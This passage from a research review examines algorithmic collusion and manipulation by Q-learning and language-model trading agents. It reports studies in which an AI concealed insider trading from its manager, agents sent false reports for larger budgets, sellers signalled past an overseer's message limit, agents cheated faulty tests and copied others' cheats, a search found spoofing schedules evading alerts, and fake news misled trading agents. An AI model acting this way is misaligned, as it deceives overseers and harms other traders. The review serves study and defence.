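With the largest random orders, the contrarian investors actually make money, because they too are trading against the noise traders' mistakes.

### A threat that nobody planned

When noise is low, the previous price closely reflects how heavily the programs traded. They learn to trade cautiously after a moderate price change and aggressively after a sharp one. Game theorists call this a price-trigger strategy. It deters a trader from buying too much, because the resulting price change sets off a period of competition that hurts all the traders.

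The spell of competition has to last long enough to deter traders from breaking ranks. In the toy example, a trader who breaks ranks can buy 4.5 units and earn 20.25 dollars instead of 18. Suppose both traders then compete for one period, earning 16 dollars each, before they return to restraint. With the simulations' discount factor of 0.95, breaking ranks is worth 20.25 + 0.95 × 16 = 35.45 dollars over the two periods, which is more than the 18 + 0.95 × 18 = 35.10 dollars from restraint. If the competition lasts two periods, breaking ranks is worth 49.89 dollars over three periods, which is less than the 51.35 dollars from restraint.

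According to Dou and colleagues, Q-learning programs reach the same outcome in stages, without making this calculation. At first they trade mostly at random. In the toy example, the most profitable response to a rival that buys anywhere between 3 and 4 units, or 3.5 on average, is to buy 4.25 units, so both programs come to assign a high value to aggressive trading.

As random experiments become rarer, each program faces a rival that trades aggressively instead of randomly. Profits fall, and so do the programs' estimates of the profit from aggressive trading. In situations that follow a moderate price change, these estimates eventually drop below those for cautious trading. Both programs then trade cautiously, which produces another moderate price change and recreates the same profitable situation. Each repetition raises the estimate for cautious trading. After a sharp price change, aggressive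 trading still has the highest estimate, so the programs compete for a while. This works as a punishment, although neither program has inferred what the other did.

After training, the researchers tested for the threat by adding a surprise order to the noise traders' orders. A surprise equal to 0.25 percent of a program's usual order had no effect on later trading. Surprises of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all made the programs trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and slightly more aggressively in the period after that. A trigger should produce this pattern, with no response to small price changes and the same response to all large ones.

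An even more convincing test was to hide the previous price from the programs. The threat depends on knowing that price, and without it the programs' extra profit fell to zero.

### When bad luck looks like a bad strategy

When there is a lot of noise, the previous price is nearly useless as a sign of what the programs did. They stop reacting to it but still trade cautiously. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period, it earned more at its rival's expense. The rival did not retaliate, yet the program immediately went back to trading cautiously.

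Dou and colleagues trace this to a bias in how the programs learn. If noise traders happen to buy at the same time as a program, they raise the price it pays for every unit, so larger orders have more variable profits. Suppose a cautious trade always earns $18, while an aggressive trade is equally likely to gain $120 or lose $80, for an average profit of $20. The program starts with the correct estimate of $20 for the aggressive trade. After each aggressive trade, it moves that estimate a tenth of the way toward the result.

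If the first result is a loss, the estimate falls to

$$20 + 0.1 \times (-80 - 20) = 10$$

The program switches to the cautious trade and, having stopped making the aggressive one, never corrects its estimate of it. If the first result is a gain, the estimate rises to 30 and the program keeps making the aggressive trade. If two losses follow, the estimate falls to 9.1 and the program gives up on the trade. It may return to the trade after an occasional random experiment, but another bad run will make it stop again, and eventually the experiments end.

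The program corrects estimates that are too high, because it acts on them, but not estimates that are too low. This bias would cost a program money if it were the only one to have it, but when both do, each gets better prices because the other trades cautiously. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the price trigger "artificial intelligence".

Collusion is weakest at intermediate noise levels, where the trigger has become unreliable but the learning bias is still modest. When there are few contrarian investors, the bias rather than the trigger drives collusion at every noise level, because prices then reveal too little about the programs' trades. Patience affects only trigger-based collusion, so programs that gave more weight to future rewards colluded more when noise was low, but this made little difference when noise was high.

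*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects to calling any of this collusion, because collusion means a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement or intent. This is partly a dispute about words, since economists have long used "tacit collusion" for such cases. But the objection has some merit for the learning bias, where each program makes the same mistake independently and none is held back by the others. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that Calvano and co-authors might not count this as collusion.

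The distinction hardly matters to people who trade against the programs, since both mechanisms make prices less informative and trading more expensive. It matters more for whether the profits would last, because a trader who discovers the mistake can start profiting from it immediately, without the retaliation that follows deviating from a price-trigger strategy.

### Market makers that don't undercut each other

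Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, studied failed learning in a market with two Q-learning market makers. The market makers have no record of past prices or trades to react to, so neither can punish the other for undercutting. Both offer to sell a share to each of a million clients in turn. The share is worth either 0 or 4, with equal odds. Clients know its value but also have personal reasons for wanting to own it or not, and they buy if the lower offer is below what the share is worth to them.

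Charging the average value of 2 would lose money, because clients buy more often when the share is worth 4. The break-even price is 2.68, and competition should bring the price down to about that level. Instead, the final price averaged 4.97 over 1,000 runs and was above the competitive price in every run. When both market makers charge 5, each earns an average of 0.30 per client. Either could earn 0.59 by charging 4.90 and taking all of the other's clients, but the programs fail to learn this.

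The detection-time formula gives a rough idea why. Undercutting earns an extra 0.29 per client, but its profit has a standard deviation of 1.71, because some clients don't buy and some of the shares sold turn out to be worth 4. It would take about

$$\left(\frac{2 \times 1.71}{0.29}\right)^2 \approx 139$$

clients for the advantage to stand out at two standard deviations. The programs' random experiments cover each price only about 90 times on average, and most of them happen early, while the rival's price is still changing.

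This explanation also accounts for results that standard theory does not predict. Prices rise when clients' personal reasons for trading vary more, because profits become noisier. Adding more market makers brings prices closer to the competitive level, although in theory two should be enough to reach it. When the market makers' costs change after training, they quickly raise their prices if costs rise but leave them unchanged if costs fall. Researchers could look for these patterns in real markets, though a slow human dealer might produce some of them too.

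The size of the smallest price step also matters. A large step makes undercutting expensive, but a very small one spreads the programs' experiments over so many prices that they learn less about each. *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (2022) similarly finds that large steps obstruct competition between market-making programs, while smaller steps lower trading costs but slow learning. It also cites Christie and Schultz, who showed in 1994 that human market makers were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between bids and asks at a quarter of a dollar or more. Many people took this as evidence of tacit collusion.

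Colliard and colleagues tested whether a firm would benefit from making its program experiment more. The program undercuts its rival more often and earns more for a while, but the rival's program eventually lowers its price too, and both firms end up worse off. Neither firm therefore has much reason to make its program experiment more, even though they compete.

Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks (2025) found a different remedy. When they gave Q-learning market makers a little information about market prices and the basic rule that the market maker with the best price gets all the trades, prices became competitive. Every professional market maker already knows this, so the high prices in the other simulations probably overstate what well-designed programs would charge.

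### Programs that plan a bubble together

In all of these experiments, the programs profited by trading too little or charging too much, without misleading anyone about the value of an asset. A second paper by the same three economists, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), describes behavior much closer to manipulation. Its programs have a planning module that anticipates how a trade now will affect later opportunities. Its market also contains trend followers and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing only to a limited extent.

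In Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, trading programs learned to buy together when an asset's value rose, pushing the price above the new value. The rising price attracted trend followers. The programs then sold their holdings at inflated prices, and the price fell back to the asset's value. They could also do the reverse after bad news. Programs without a planning module did not learn this pattern.

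Coordinating on such a scheme should be difficult. Suppose a stock is worth 104 dollars, and two programs have each bought 100 shares at an average price of 103. Trend followers have driven the price up to 110, and each share the programs sell lowers it by two cents. If both sell at the same pace, the price falls to 106, they receive 108 per share on average, and each makes a profit of 500 dollars. If one sells all its shares first, it makes 600 dollars and the other makes 400. Each therefore has a reason to sell before the other, so the plan could fail before the price peaks.

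Punishment is also weak, because a program that defects early may prevent a large bubble from forming, and Dou notes that defection is hard to penalize without one. The programs overcome both problems without communicating, by using what the paper calls compounded price-trigger rules, a more elaborate version of the triggers described above.

This is manipulation as defined here, since the rising price misleads trend followers about the asset's value. Mizuta had already shown that a single program could learn to exploit trend followers. The new result is that several programs can learn to do it together, even though each could gain by betraying the others.

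But the programs converge on this behavior when trend following is strong, and real trend followers who kept losing money would have a reason to stop. The experiment is therefore better evidence that programs can learn to manipulate prices than that the manipulation would persist.

### Would this happen outside a simulation?

Dou and colleagues ran their trading programs until every program's strategy had stayed the same for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods in total. Even 20 million periods would take about 80,000 years if each period were a trading day, and more than three years of trading if each were a second. Hao Yang, who discussed the paper at a workshop, asked whether anyone really trains trading programs for so long, and whether market conditions would stay the same in the meantime.

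Dou and colleagues reply that firms first train such programs in simulated markets, where long training takes little real time. All 1,000 runs of one of their experiments take at most six hours on 400 processor cores. This answers the objection about time, but the programs in their experiments train with the same partners they later trade with. A real firm can't do that in its own simulator, because its rivals keep their programs secret.

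Nicolas Eschenbaum and co-authors tested something similar with pricing programs in "Robust Algorithmic Collusion" (2022). The programs colluded with the partners they had trained with, but collusion broke down when they met programs from other training runs. Price triggers may be fragile in the same way, since each program has to react to prices as the other expects. The learning bias should persist better when programs train separately, because a program that has wrongly given up on aggressive trading will be cautious whoever it trades against.

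The programs also share the same learning method and the same perfect information about the asset's value. The results held up when Dou and colleagues varied the learning rate, gave the two programs different rates, and had the market maker use Q-learning too. But a mix of Q-learners, human traders and programs with fixed rules would be a harder test. The market is also simple. Nothing that happens to the asset in one period affects its value in the next, and no new firm can enter when profits become attractive.

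Some evidence suggests that the learning bias also occurs in other markets. Yang pointed out that Colliard and colleagues found a similar preference for safe actions. A similar preference also appeared in Yang's own simulations of currency attacks, in which Q-learning speculators attacked less often.

Goldstein argues that experiments with AI agents are fairly easy to generalize. People may behave differently in a laboratory than in the field, but AI agents "do not know the difference between the two". This is true of a Q-learning program that stores what it learns in a table of numbers, because the same situations and rewards will teach it the same behavior whether or not the money is real.

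In these experiments, hiding one price eliminates collusion, adding noise replaces one mechanism with another, and a little knowledge about how customers choose makes prices competitive. The situations and rewards in a real market will differ from the simulations in far more ways than these. The outcome also depends on the program. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learning programs and language models on the same decision about withdrawing money from a mutual fund. The Q-learners coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, while the language models' differing beliefs made coordination harder.

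Results from Q-learning simulations are arguably harder to generalize to real markets than results from laboratory experiments with people. Lab subjects and human traders are both human, but a firm's actual trading program may have little in common with a Q-learning table. It is also hard to check the results against live markets because, as Goldstein notes, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

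### Does competition favor collusion?

More competitors make collusion harder. Calvano and co-authors found that collusion weakened as they added sellers, and in simulations by Dou and colleagues, the share of the cartel's extra profit that traders captured fell as the number of informed traders grew from four to nine. But even a smaller share can raise profits substantially, because traders would earn so little by competing. In the toy example, nine traders would earn 1.44 dollars each if they competed and 4 dollars each as a cartel. Capturing a tenth of that difference would raise their profits by 18 percent, about twice the percentage gain for two traders who captured three-quarters of the difference in their own market.

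Besides the number of traders, it matters which strategies survive competition, and that depends on what firms compare their profits with. In "The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior" (1997), Fernando Vega-Redondo studied firms that copy whichever rival earned the most and occasionally try something else. Suppose two firms have no costs and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. In a cartel, each produces 3 units and earns 18. If one of them tries 4 units, it earns 20 and the other earns 15. The other firm then copies it, and one of them can get ahead again by producing more.

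| What happens | Leader's output | Other firm's output | Price | Leader's profit | Other firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| One firm expands | 4 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| The other copies it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| One firm expands | 5 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| The other copies it | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| One firm expands | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| The other copies it | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

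Both firms sell at the same price, so as long as that price is above zero, the one that sells more earns more. If one firm raises its output from 4 units to 5, its profit falls from 16 to 15, but the other firm's profit falls to 12, so the other firm copies it. A firm that went back to producing less would earn less than its rival, so the rival wouldn't copy it. Copying therefore breaks up the cartel and keeps raising output past the level where ordinary profit-seeking firms would stop, until the price falls to cost.

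The same arithmetic applies to the two traders in the toy example. If they copy whoever earned more, they end up buying 6 units each, and the price rises to the asset's value. The traders then make no profit, but everyone else gets an accurate price.

A program that learns from its own long-run reward would not follow this path. It compares its profit from one action with its own profit from another, so it has no reason to go from 16 to 15 just because its rival would do even worse. It may not leave the cartel either. Suppose that if it expands from 3 units to 4, its rival will match it forever. It then earns 20 once and 16 in every later period, instead of 18 every time. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, restraint is better if

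$$\frac{18}{1-\gamma} > 20 + \frac{16\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is true whenever $\gamma$ is greater than 0.5.

Punishment can deter a program that learns from its own reward, but it doesn't stop selection by relative profit. Suppose one trader stops holding back and buys 4 units, and both then compete for two periods. Ignoring discounting, that trader earns 20 + 16 + 16 = 52 dollars and the other earns 15 + 16 + 16 = 47. Each could have earned 54 if both had held back, so a program that learns from its own reward should keep holding back. But an investor who compares the two traders' records will put money into the one that earned 52, because the punishment lowers both traders' profits equally and leaves the 5-dollar gap between them.

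Training can therefore increase collusion, while copying and capital flows reduce it. Collusion that depends on the learning bias seems especially vulnerable, because a firm with a better learning method could profit immediately by trading aggressively. But the noise that misled the programs would also make this advantage hard for managers to recognize, so collusion could decline slowly.

Firms might also copy programs from other markets rather than from direct rivals. Colluding programs that earn 18 dollars each would then look better than competing programs that earn 16 each. This could spread collusion if the copied programs can still collude with new partners.

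When traders copy the leader, spoofing spreads more easily than holding back. A trader who holds back improves prices for its rivals, so a rival who does not hold back always earns more. A successful spoofer keeps its gain while the traders who believed its orders take the losses, so it rises in the rankings and attracts imitators, at least until too few people trust the order book. Coordinated bubbles fall in between. The programs take money from trend followers together, but the one that sells first earns $600 and the other earns $400. If firms kept copying the first seller, their programs would sell earlier and earlier until there was no bubble left to sell into.

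## Do trading agents built on language models deceive or collude?

A Q-learning trader starts out knowing nothing about markets and learns everything from profit and loss. A trading agent built on a large language model has already been trained on text about spoofing, cartels and securities law before it places its first order. The model is given its goal as an instruction in plain language. Software sends it a description of the market, often with news and notes on earlier trades, and carries out the orders it writes back.

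A trading agent built on a language model can already describe how to spoof, so it doesn't need to discover the tactic by trial and error. It can also recognize spoofing as illegal, and its developers have usually trained it to refuse some harmful requests. Many of these agents never learn from trading profit, because their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, stay fixed while they trade. Competition can favor manipulative versions of these agents only by acting on something else, such as a firm's choice of model or the wording of the instructions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of 185 studies, describes other agents that do adapt, by rereading their past results, by further training, or by rewriting their own strategy code.

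In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio and gave it an inside tip. GPT-4 traded on the tip and hid this from its manager, and did both more often under pressure. That model is long out of date, and it deceived a supervisor, not other traders. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) rebuilds the scenario with tighter controls, writing the trade into the agent's history whether or not the model chose to make it and varying what the manager already knows, so that researchers can separate lying about a trade from deciding to make it.

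### Honest jobs in a simulated order book

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, would manipulate the market when given ordinary trading jobs. The test consisted of 1,680 simulated 12-minute sessions. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reasons for any rejected orders, then replied with new orders. Its job was to buy 40 lots (standard trading units) cheaply in half the sessions, and to act as a market maker holding at most 30 lots in the rest.

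Software scanned each session for several spoofing and layering patterns and for self-matches, in which two of a trader's own orders trade against each other. The buyers triggered no alerts. The market makers triggered a few, all of them self-matches. The table gives the results for market makers with no pre-trade checks and with the full set. Volume is the number of lots bought or sold, whichever is smaller.

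| Model | Instructions | Pre-trade checks | Sessions with alerts | Average volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet | Task only | Full | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet | With reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet | With reminder | Full | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku | Task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku | Task only | Full | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku | With reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
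| Haiku | With reminder | Full | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

A market maker can easily trade with itself by accident, although these self-matches look like wash trading. For example, if it has an old offer to sell at 100.02 and the price rises, it might bid 100.03 without cancelling the offer. It then buys from itself and gains nothing, so this isn't functional deception.

A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced Sonnet's alerts without detectably reducing its trading volume. Haiku rarely triggered alerts, and the reminder only made it trade less. The pre-trade checks eliminated alerts for both models, but they reject any order that would trade against the account's own orders, so a self-match alert could not have occurred. The checks also reduced Sonnet's volume by about 15 percent, mostly because of a rule against placing orders at a third price level.

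The absence of spoofing alerts in 300 market-making sessions without checks is mildly reassuring. If the models spoofed in 1 percent of such sessions, 300 sessions would still have about a 5 percent chance of showing no cases, so a firm that ran a thousand sessions a day might have as many as ten cases a day.

The setup also gave the models little reason to spoof. In one version of the simulated market, other traders move their quotes only when one side of the book far outweighs the other. With the simulator's default settings, and ignoring random orders, a false display must exceed 40 lots to move those quotes. If a display that large traded by accident, the market maker would have broken its limit of 30 lots. Haiku also traded in a version where smaller displays could work.

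A model that didn't already plan to spoof had little chance to learn that spoofing was profitable. It made about 12 decisions per session and remembered nothing from one session to the next, whereas the earlier spoofing example needed about 49 rounds to show a clear profit. Nandi and colleagues also didn't use the results of one session to choose the model or instructions for the next. Their experiment therefore tests whether these models manipulate spontaneously, without any selection that could make manipulation more common.

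### A model that refuses and a search that doesn't

The researchers also asked Sonnet directly for help with spoofing. They described the simulator and its alert rules and asked for a schedule of orders that would profit from moving the price without triggering an alert. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. The researchers tried only one wording, so the result is weak evidence of how hard the refusal would be to get around.

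A simple random search found a way to spoof without triggering alerts, which Sonnet would not do. The search varied the number, size and timing of false orders, scored each schedule by its gain from the price response minus a large penalty for alerts, and kept the best of 80. In one market, the winning schedule displayed 40 lots, cancelled them, and displayed another 40 slightly further from the best price. Its gain was about 81 percent of that from a hand-written spoof, and it triggered no alerts in 100 test sessions, while the hand-written spoof triggered an alert every time.

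As in Byrd's experiment, the researchers' design determined much of the result, since every schedule the search could try consisted of false orders followed by a real trade. The schedules also lost money overall, because each paid the spread on its real trades and the false orders only reduced the loss. Still, a firm could use a language model that refuses to spoof and then tune its order sizes and timings with an optimizer that doesn't distinguish spoofing from other trading.

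### High prices and few trades

Language models might collude even if they refuse to spoof, because charging a high price isn't obviously dishonest. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, partly to avoid starting a price war.

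*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied collusion in a market more like a stock exchange, where buyers and sellers both post prices. Each lot of metal cost the five sellers 80 dollars to supply and was worth 100 dollars to the five buyers, so the competitive price was 90 dollars. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The sellers all ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and could normally send each other messages.

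The researchers varied two kinds of pressure. In some sessions, an overseer read the messages and could limit them to five characters. In others, the chief executive told sellers in a message that management was scoring the average price of their trades and would decommission them if their margins were unhealthy. The number of trades in the table is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing total profit by the average profit per trade.

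| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and chief executive | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Being able to send messages made the sellers coordinate more. Pressure from the chief executive raised prices whether or not an overseer was watching. Some sellers kept signaling with single symbols, such as a downward arrow, even when their messages were cut to five characters.

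But there is no sign that coordination increased the sellers' profits. They would have earned 1,500 dollars if every agent had traded every round at 90 dollars, but they always earned far less because buyers refused to pay the higher prices. Profits varied so much across the ten sessions per condition that the ranking of the conditions is uncertain. The chief executive's message also rewarded a high average price instead of a high total profit, so sellers who held out for 96 dollars were largely following instructions. A firm that compared its agents' profits would have little reason to copy these sellers.

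High prices may not be a sign of collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a classic 1962 laboratory experiment with language models in place of people. The human traders' prices had settled close to the competitive level of $2 within five rounds. None of the three models fully matched this. A large GPT-5.4 model often improved its offers one cent at a time without closing a deal, and made two to four trades per round instead of the expected six. Agrawal and colleagues count one-cent price changes as a possible signal between colluding sellers. But this model's average price was at or below the competitive level in four of the five rounds, so its agents may just be bad at closing deals.

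### Is anyone punishing the cheaters?

Tacit collusion usually needs a threat to punish cheating. The researchers discussed in the last section found this threat among Q-learning traders by disturbing the market and watching the response. Tran and Yu (2026) used the same method on language models in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cheat for a single period, and compared its rival's later behavior in the two versions. Both versions used the same random numbers, so any difference beyond some technical noise came from the cheating.

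None of the language-model traders punished a cheater unless instructed to. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. Several other models followed rules that ignored how strongly orders move the price, which made them appear to collude in some markets.

The toy example from the first section shows how such a rule can look like collusion. There, each unit bought raises the price by a dollar, and competing traders buy 4 units each while cartel members buy 3. An agent that always buys one unit for every 4 dollars of the 12-dollar gap between price and value would buy 3 units, the same as a cartel member. If each unit raised the price by only 50 cents, competitors would buy 8 units and cartel members 6, so the agent, still buying 3, would seem even more restrained than a cartel member. If each unit raised the price by 1.50 dollars, competitors would buy 2.67 units, and the agent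 would seem unusually aggressive.

When Tran and Yu had the models set prices instead of trade, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 clearly responded to a price cut, by matching it. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses. Other models did so in up to 16 percent of theirs but didn't retaliate, so a regulator who read only the agents' written reasoning would find threats that some agents didn't carry out.

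### What training on profit teaches

Tran and Yu also trained small language models, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, using their profits as the reward. The models' strategies depended on the rival they trained against. In the pricing game, a model that trained against copies of itself learned to add a fixed markup to its costs and ignore its rival's prices. A model that trained against a rival that always copied its last price learned to keep prices high, because the rival would copy any cut and lower the model's profits. A model that trained against a rival that often undercut it learned to match the cuts.

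When the researchers paired each of the last two kinds of model with a copy of itself, both pairs charged nearly the same high price and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But the model trained against the copying rival had learned only to avoid punishment. When one copy cut its price by 10 percent, the other didn't respond, so the cut was profitable. The model trained against the cheater matched such cuts in full, which made them unprofitable in four of nine training runs. Even in those four runs, cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable.

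Selection would affect the two pairs very differently, although their profits look the same. A competitor could undercut the first pair and take its customers without resistance, while the second pair would fight back, though not very effectively.

A price war would have stopped the cheater for ten periods and earned more than matching the cheater's price. None of the language models learned to wage one unaided. In each of the main training runs, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cheat, too rarely for training to reinforce it. Q-learners, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but with 30 times as much experience. When the researchers replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen that response, the model always learned the strategy, but mostly used it only in situations like those where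 the researchers had forced it.

The same may be true of spoofing. If a model almost never tries it, because its earlier training taught it to refuse or because the idea doesn't come up, training on profit has almost nothing to reinforce. Language models would then be safer in one respect than Q-learners, which try every available action by design. But a few examples of spoofing in the training data could change that. Tran and Yu also didn't test spoofing and trained only small models, and a larger model trained for longer has more chances to try something new.

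### Firms that use different agents

Most collusion experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself, but real competitors may use different models, data and instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much these differences matter, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They set each agent's patience by instructing it how far ahead to maximize profit.

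| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
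| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the agents weakened collusion, but differences in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Oddly, three agents raised prices more than two did, but with five the effect nearly vanished.

Financial markets usually have far more than five traders, so collusion of this kind should be difficult there. It would be easier in a thinly traded asset with two or three market makers, particularly if they use the same model and give it similar instructions. If competition leads every firm to copy the most successful agent, it could remove the differences between agents that were preventing collusion.

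### Selection by rewriting the instructions

Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless phrases in a model's instructions substantially changed how far prices rose. A firm that keeps whichever instructions earn it more is therefore selecting among trading strategies, even though the model stays the same.

Prompt optimization automates this process. One language model trades, another reads the trading records and rewrites the instructions, and the cycle repeats. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) applied it to two GPT-5.2 agents that competed by setting prices. The agents started with a general instruction to maximize profit. After each round of four simulated markets, the optimizer revised additional advice that both agents shared. The optimizer could not mention specific prices or use the advice to set up a secret channel between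 the agents.

By the third revision, each agent's profit was closer to its monopoly level, and prices were steadier. Total profit hardly changed because the original agents already charged more than the competitive price. The two agents mainly improved at coordinating steadily, and this improvement carried over to new markets.

The revised instructions advised agents to avoid matching a rival's price exactly, to keep a stable discount from the highest price, and to "ratchet" upward when competitors' prices rose, without ever mentioning collusion. Each piece of advice sounds reasonable on its own, but if both sellers follow it, a price increase by one leads the other to raise its price too, and neither has much reason to undercut.

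Tian's optimizer used only 360 market periods, compared with at least 20 million for the Q-learners of Dou and colleagues. The language model already encoded some information about pricing, so the optimizer only had to adjust the emphasis. But the setup favored collusion in a way that competition between firms would not, because both agents always received the same instructions and the optimizer tried to raise their combined profit.

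In the toy example, such an optimizer would choose "buy 3 units" over "buy 4 units", because two traders earn 36 dollars in total when each buys 3 units and 32 dollars when each buys 4. A firm that optimized only its own agent against a rival who buys 3 units would choose "buy 4.5 units", which raises its profit from 18 to 20.25 dollars. Tian's result therefore applies best to two firms that buy their instructions from the same supplier, or to a supplier that tunes the instructions to raise its customers' total profit.

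Spoofing would not need such an arrangement, because a single firm can profit from it. Suppose an optimizer finds in a market maker's records that sales went well after the agent displayed large bids. It might add the advice "keep a large presence on the opposite side while selling" and keep it if profits rise. Nobody would have asked for spoofing, and the agent may follow the advice because nothing in it sounds illegal. This example is hypothetical, since the agents in Tian's market set prices and have no order book in which to place false bids. A compliance officer could read the advice, which is easier than finding a spoof in a table of numbers.

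Firms can also select agents by deciding which ones get more capital, and this may reward agents for deceiving the firm. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) simulates a trading desk where two language-model traders report to a manager who never sees their actual trades. In one version, a trader's budget depends on what it really did, so a false report gains it nothing. In the other, the manager divides the money according to the reports, so a false report can win a trader a larger budget. Foster and Young's hedge fund managers exploited the same weakness, because investors saw the fund's returns but not its holdings.

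### Two findings from outside trading

Two studies outside financial markets show how selection can spread deception among language models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, and trained each model on the versions the audience preferred. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

The models became more persuasive, and harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons. The largest relative increase was in false claims on social media by Qwen, a Chinese model, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts under one training method. Some other increases were small. Under the same method, false claims in sales pitches by Llama, a model from Meta, rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. The one exception was Llama's false claims on social media, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent.

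It isn't clear that the false claims persuaded the audience. With the other training method, Qwen's sales pitches contained over 50% more false claims than before, but its success rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The increase in deception may partly be a side effect of a more confident style. The study is still a warning for any firm that trains an agent to write about assets it owns. In Byrd's social media experiment, the learning trader chose how positive its posts should be, while the language model that wrote them stayed fixed. Training that model on profit too would add a second source of deception.

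Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined whether language models copy each other's cheating. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test. No correct solution could pass the test, and the instructions forbade the tricks that would pass it. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

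The models' weights never changed, so a strategy can spread through a group of language models within minutes if the agents read each other's work. Trading firms don't share their records with rivals, but several agents inside one firm might share a log of past trades and profits. If one agent spoofed and the trade was logged as a success, the others could copy the tactic long before anyone compared the agents' annual results.

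Blocking cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who saw them still cheated. These agents had seen a working method in the record. A firm that blocks a manipulative order but leaves it in a log that its other agents can read could have the same problem. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents where nobody labeled the cheats as accepted, cheating reached 30 percent after a few rounds without warnings and 12 percent with them.

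The comparison with trading is limited because the programming agents had to cheat or fail the test, whereas a trader can usually earn something honestly. Spoofing also becomes less profitable as other traders stop trusting the order book, but an agent can exploit a faulty test any number of times. Models also differ greatly in how readily they copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. Vaid notes, however, that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A firm that chooses a model only for its profits might end up with an easily influenced one.

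### How much real money do these agents trade?

Some language-model agents already trade with real money. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes public contests in which agents trade with real or simulated funds, and models trained directly on trading rewards. Brokers are also opening their services to agents. Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, lets customers use an agent to place and cancel orders, according to documentation cited by Nandi and colleagues.

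Large institutions seem more cautious. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that professional traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. These agents' share of trading volume is unclear, but probably still small.

Selection could nevertheless work well on retail services, where thousands of customers can write their own instructions, abandon the ones that lose money and share the ones that seem to make money. Most of these customers wouldn't have enough money to move the price of a large stock, but they might move the price of a thinly traded one, particularly if many of them copied the same instructions.

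Agents that read the news are also new targets for manipulators. Ren and colleagues describe AutoRedTrader, a program that wrote fake financial news and refined it according to how a trading agent reacted. About 69 percent of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and 27 percent changed the trade. An agent may trade on a suspicious story within seconds, while a human may hesitate or call someone. If many agents use the same model, a story that misleads one will probably mislead others, which makes finding such a story more profitable.

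If one of these agents manipulated a market, it could be hard to tell where the idea came from. The customer might have asked for it, an optimizer might have written it into the instructions, or the model might have come up with it during a trade. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single trading decision.

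## What do spoofing prosecutions show about where manipulation comes from?

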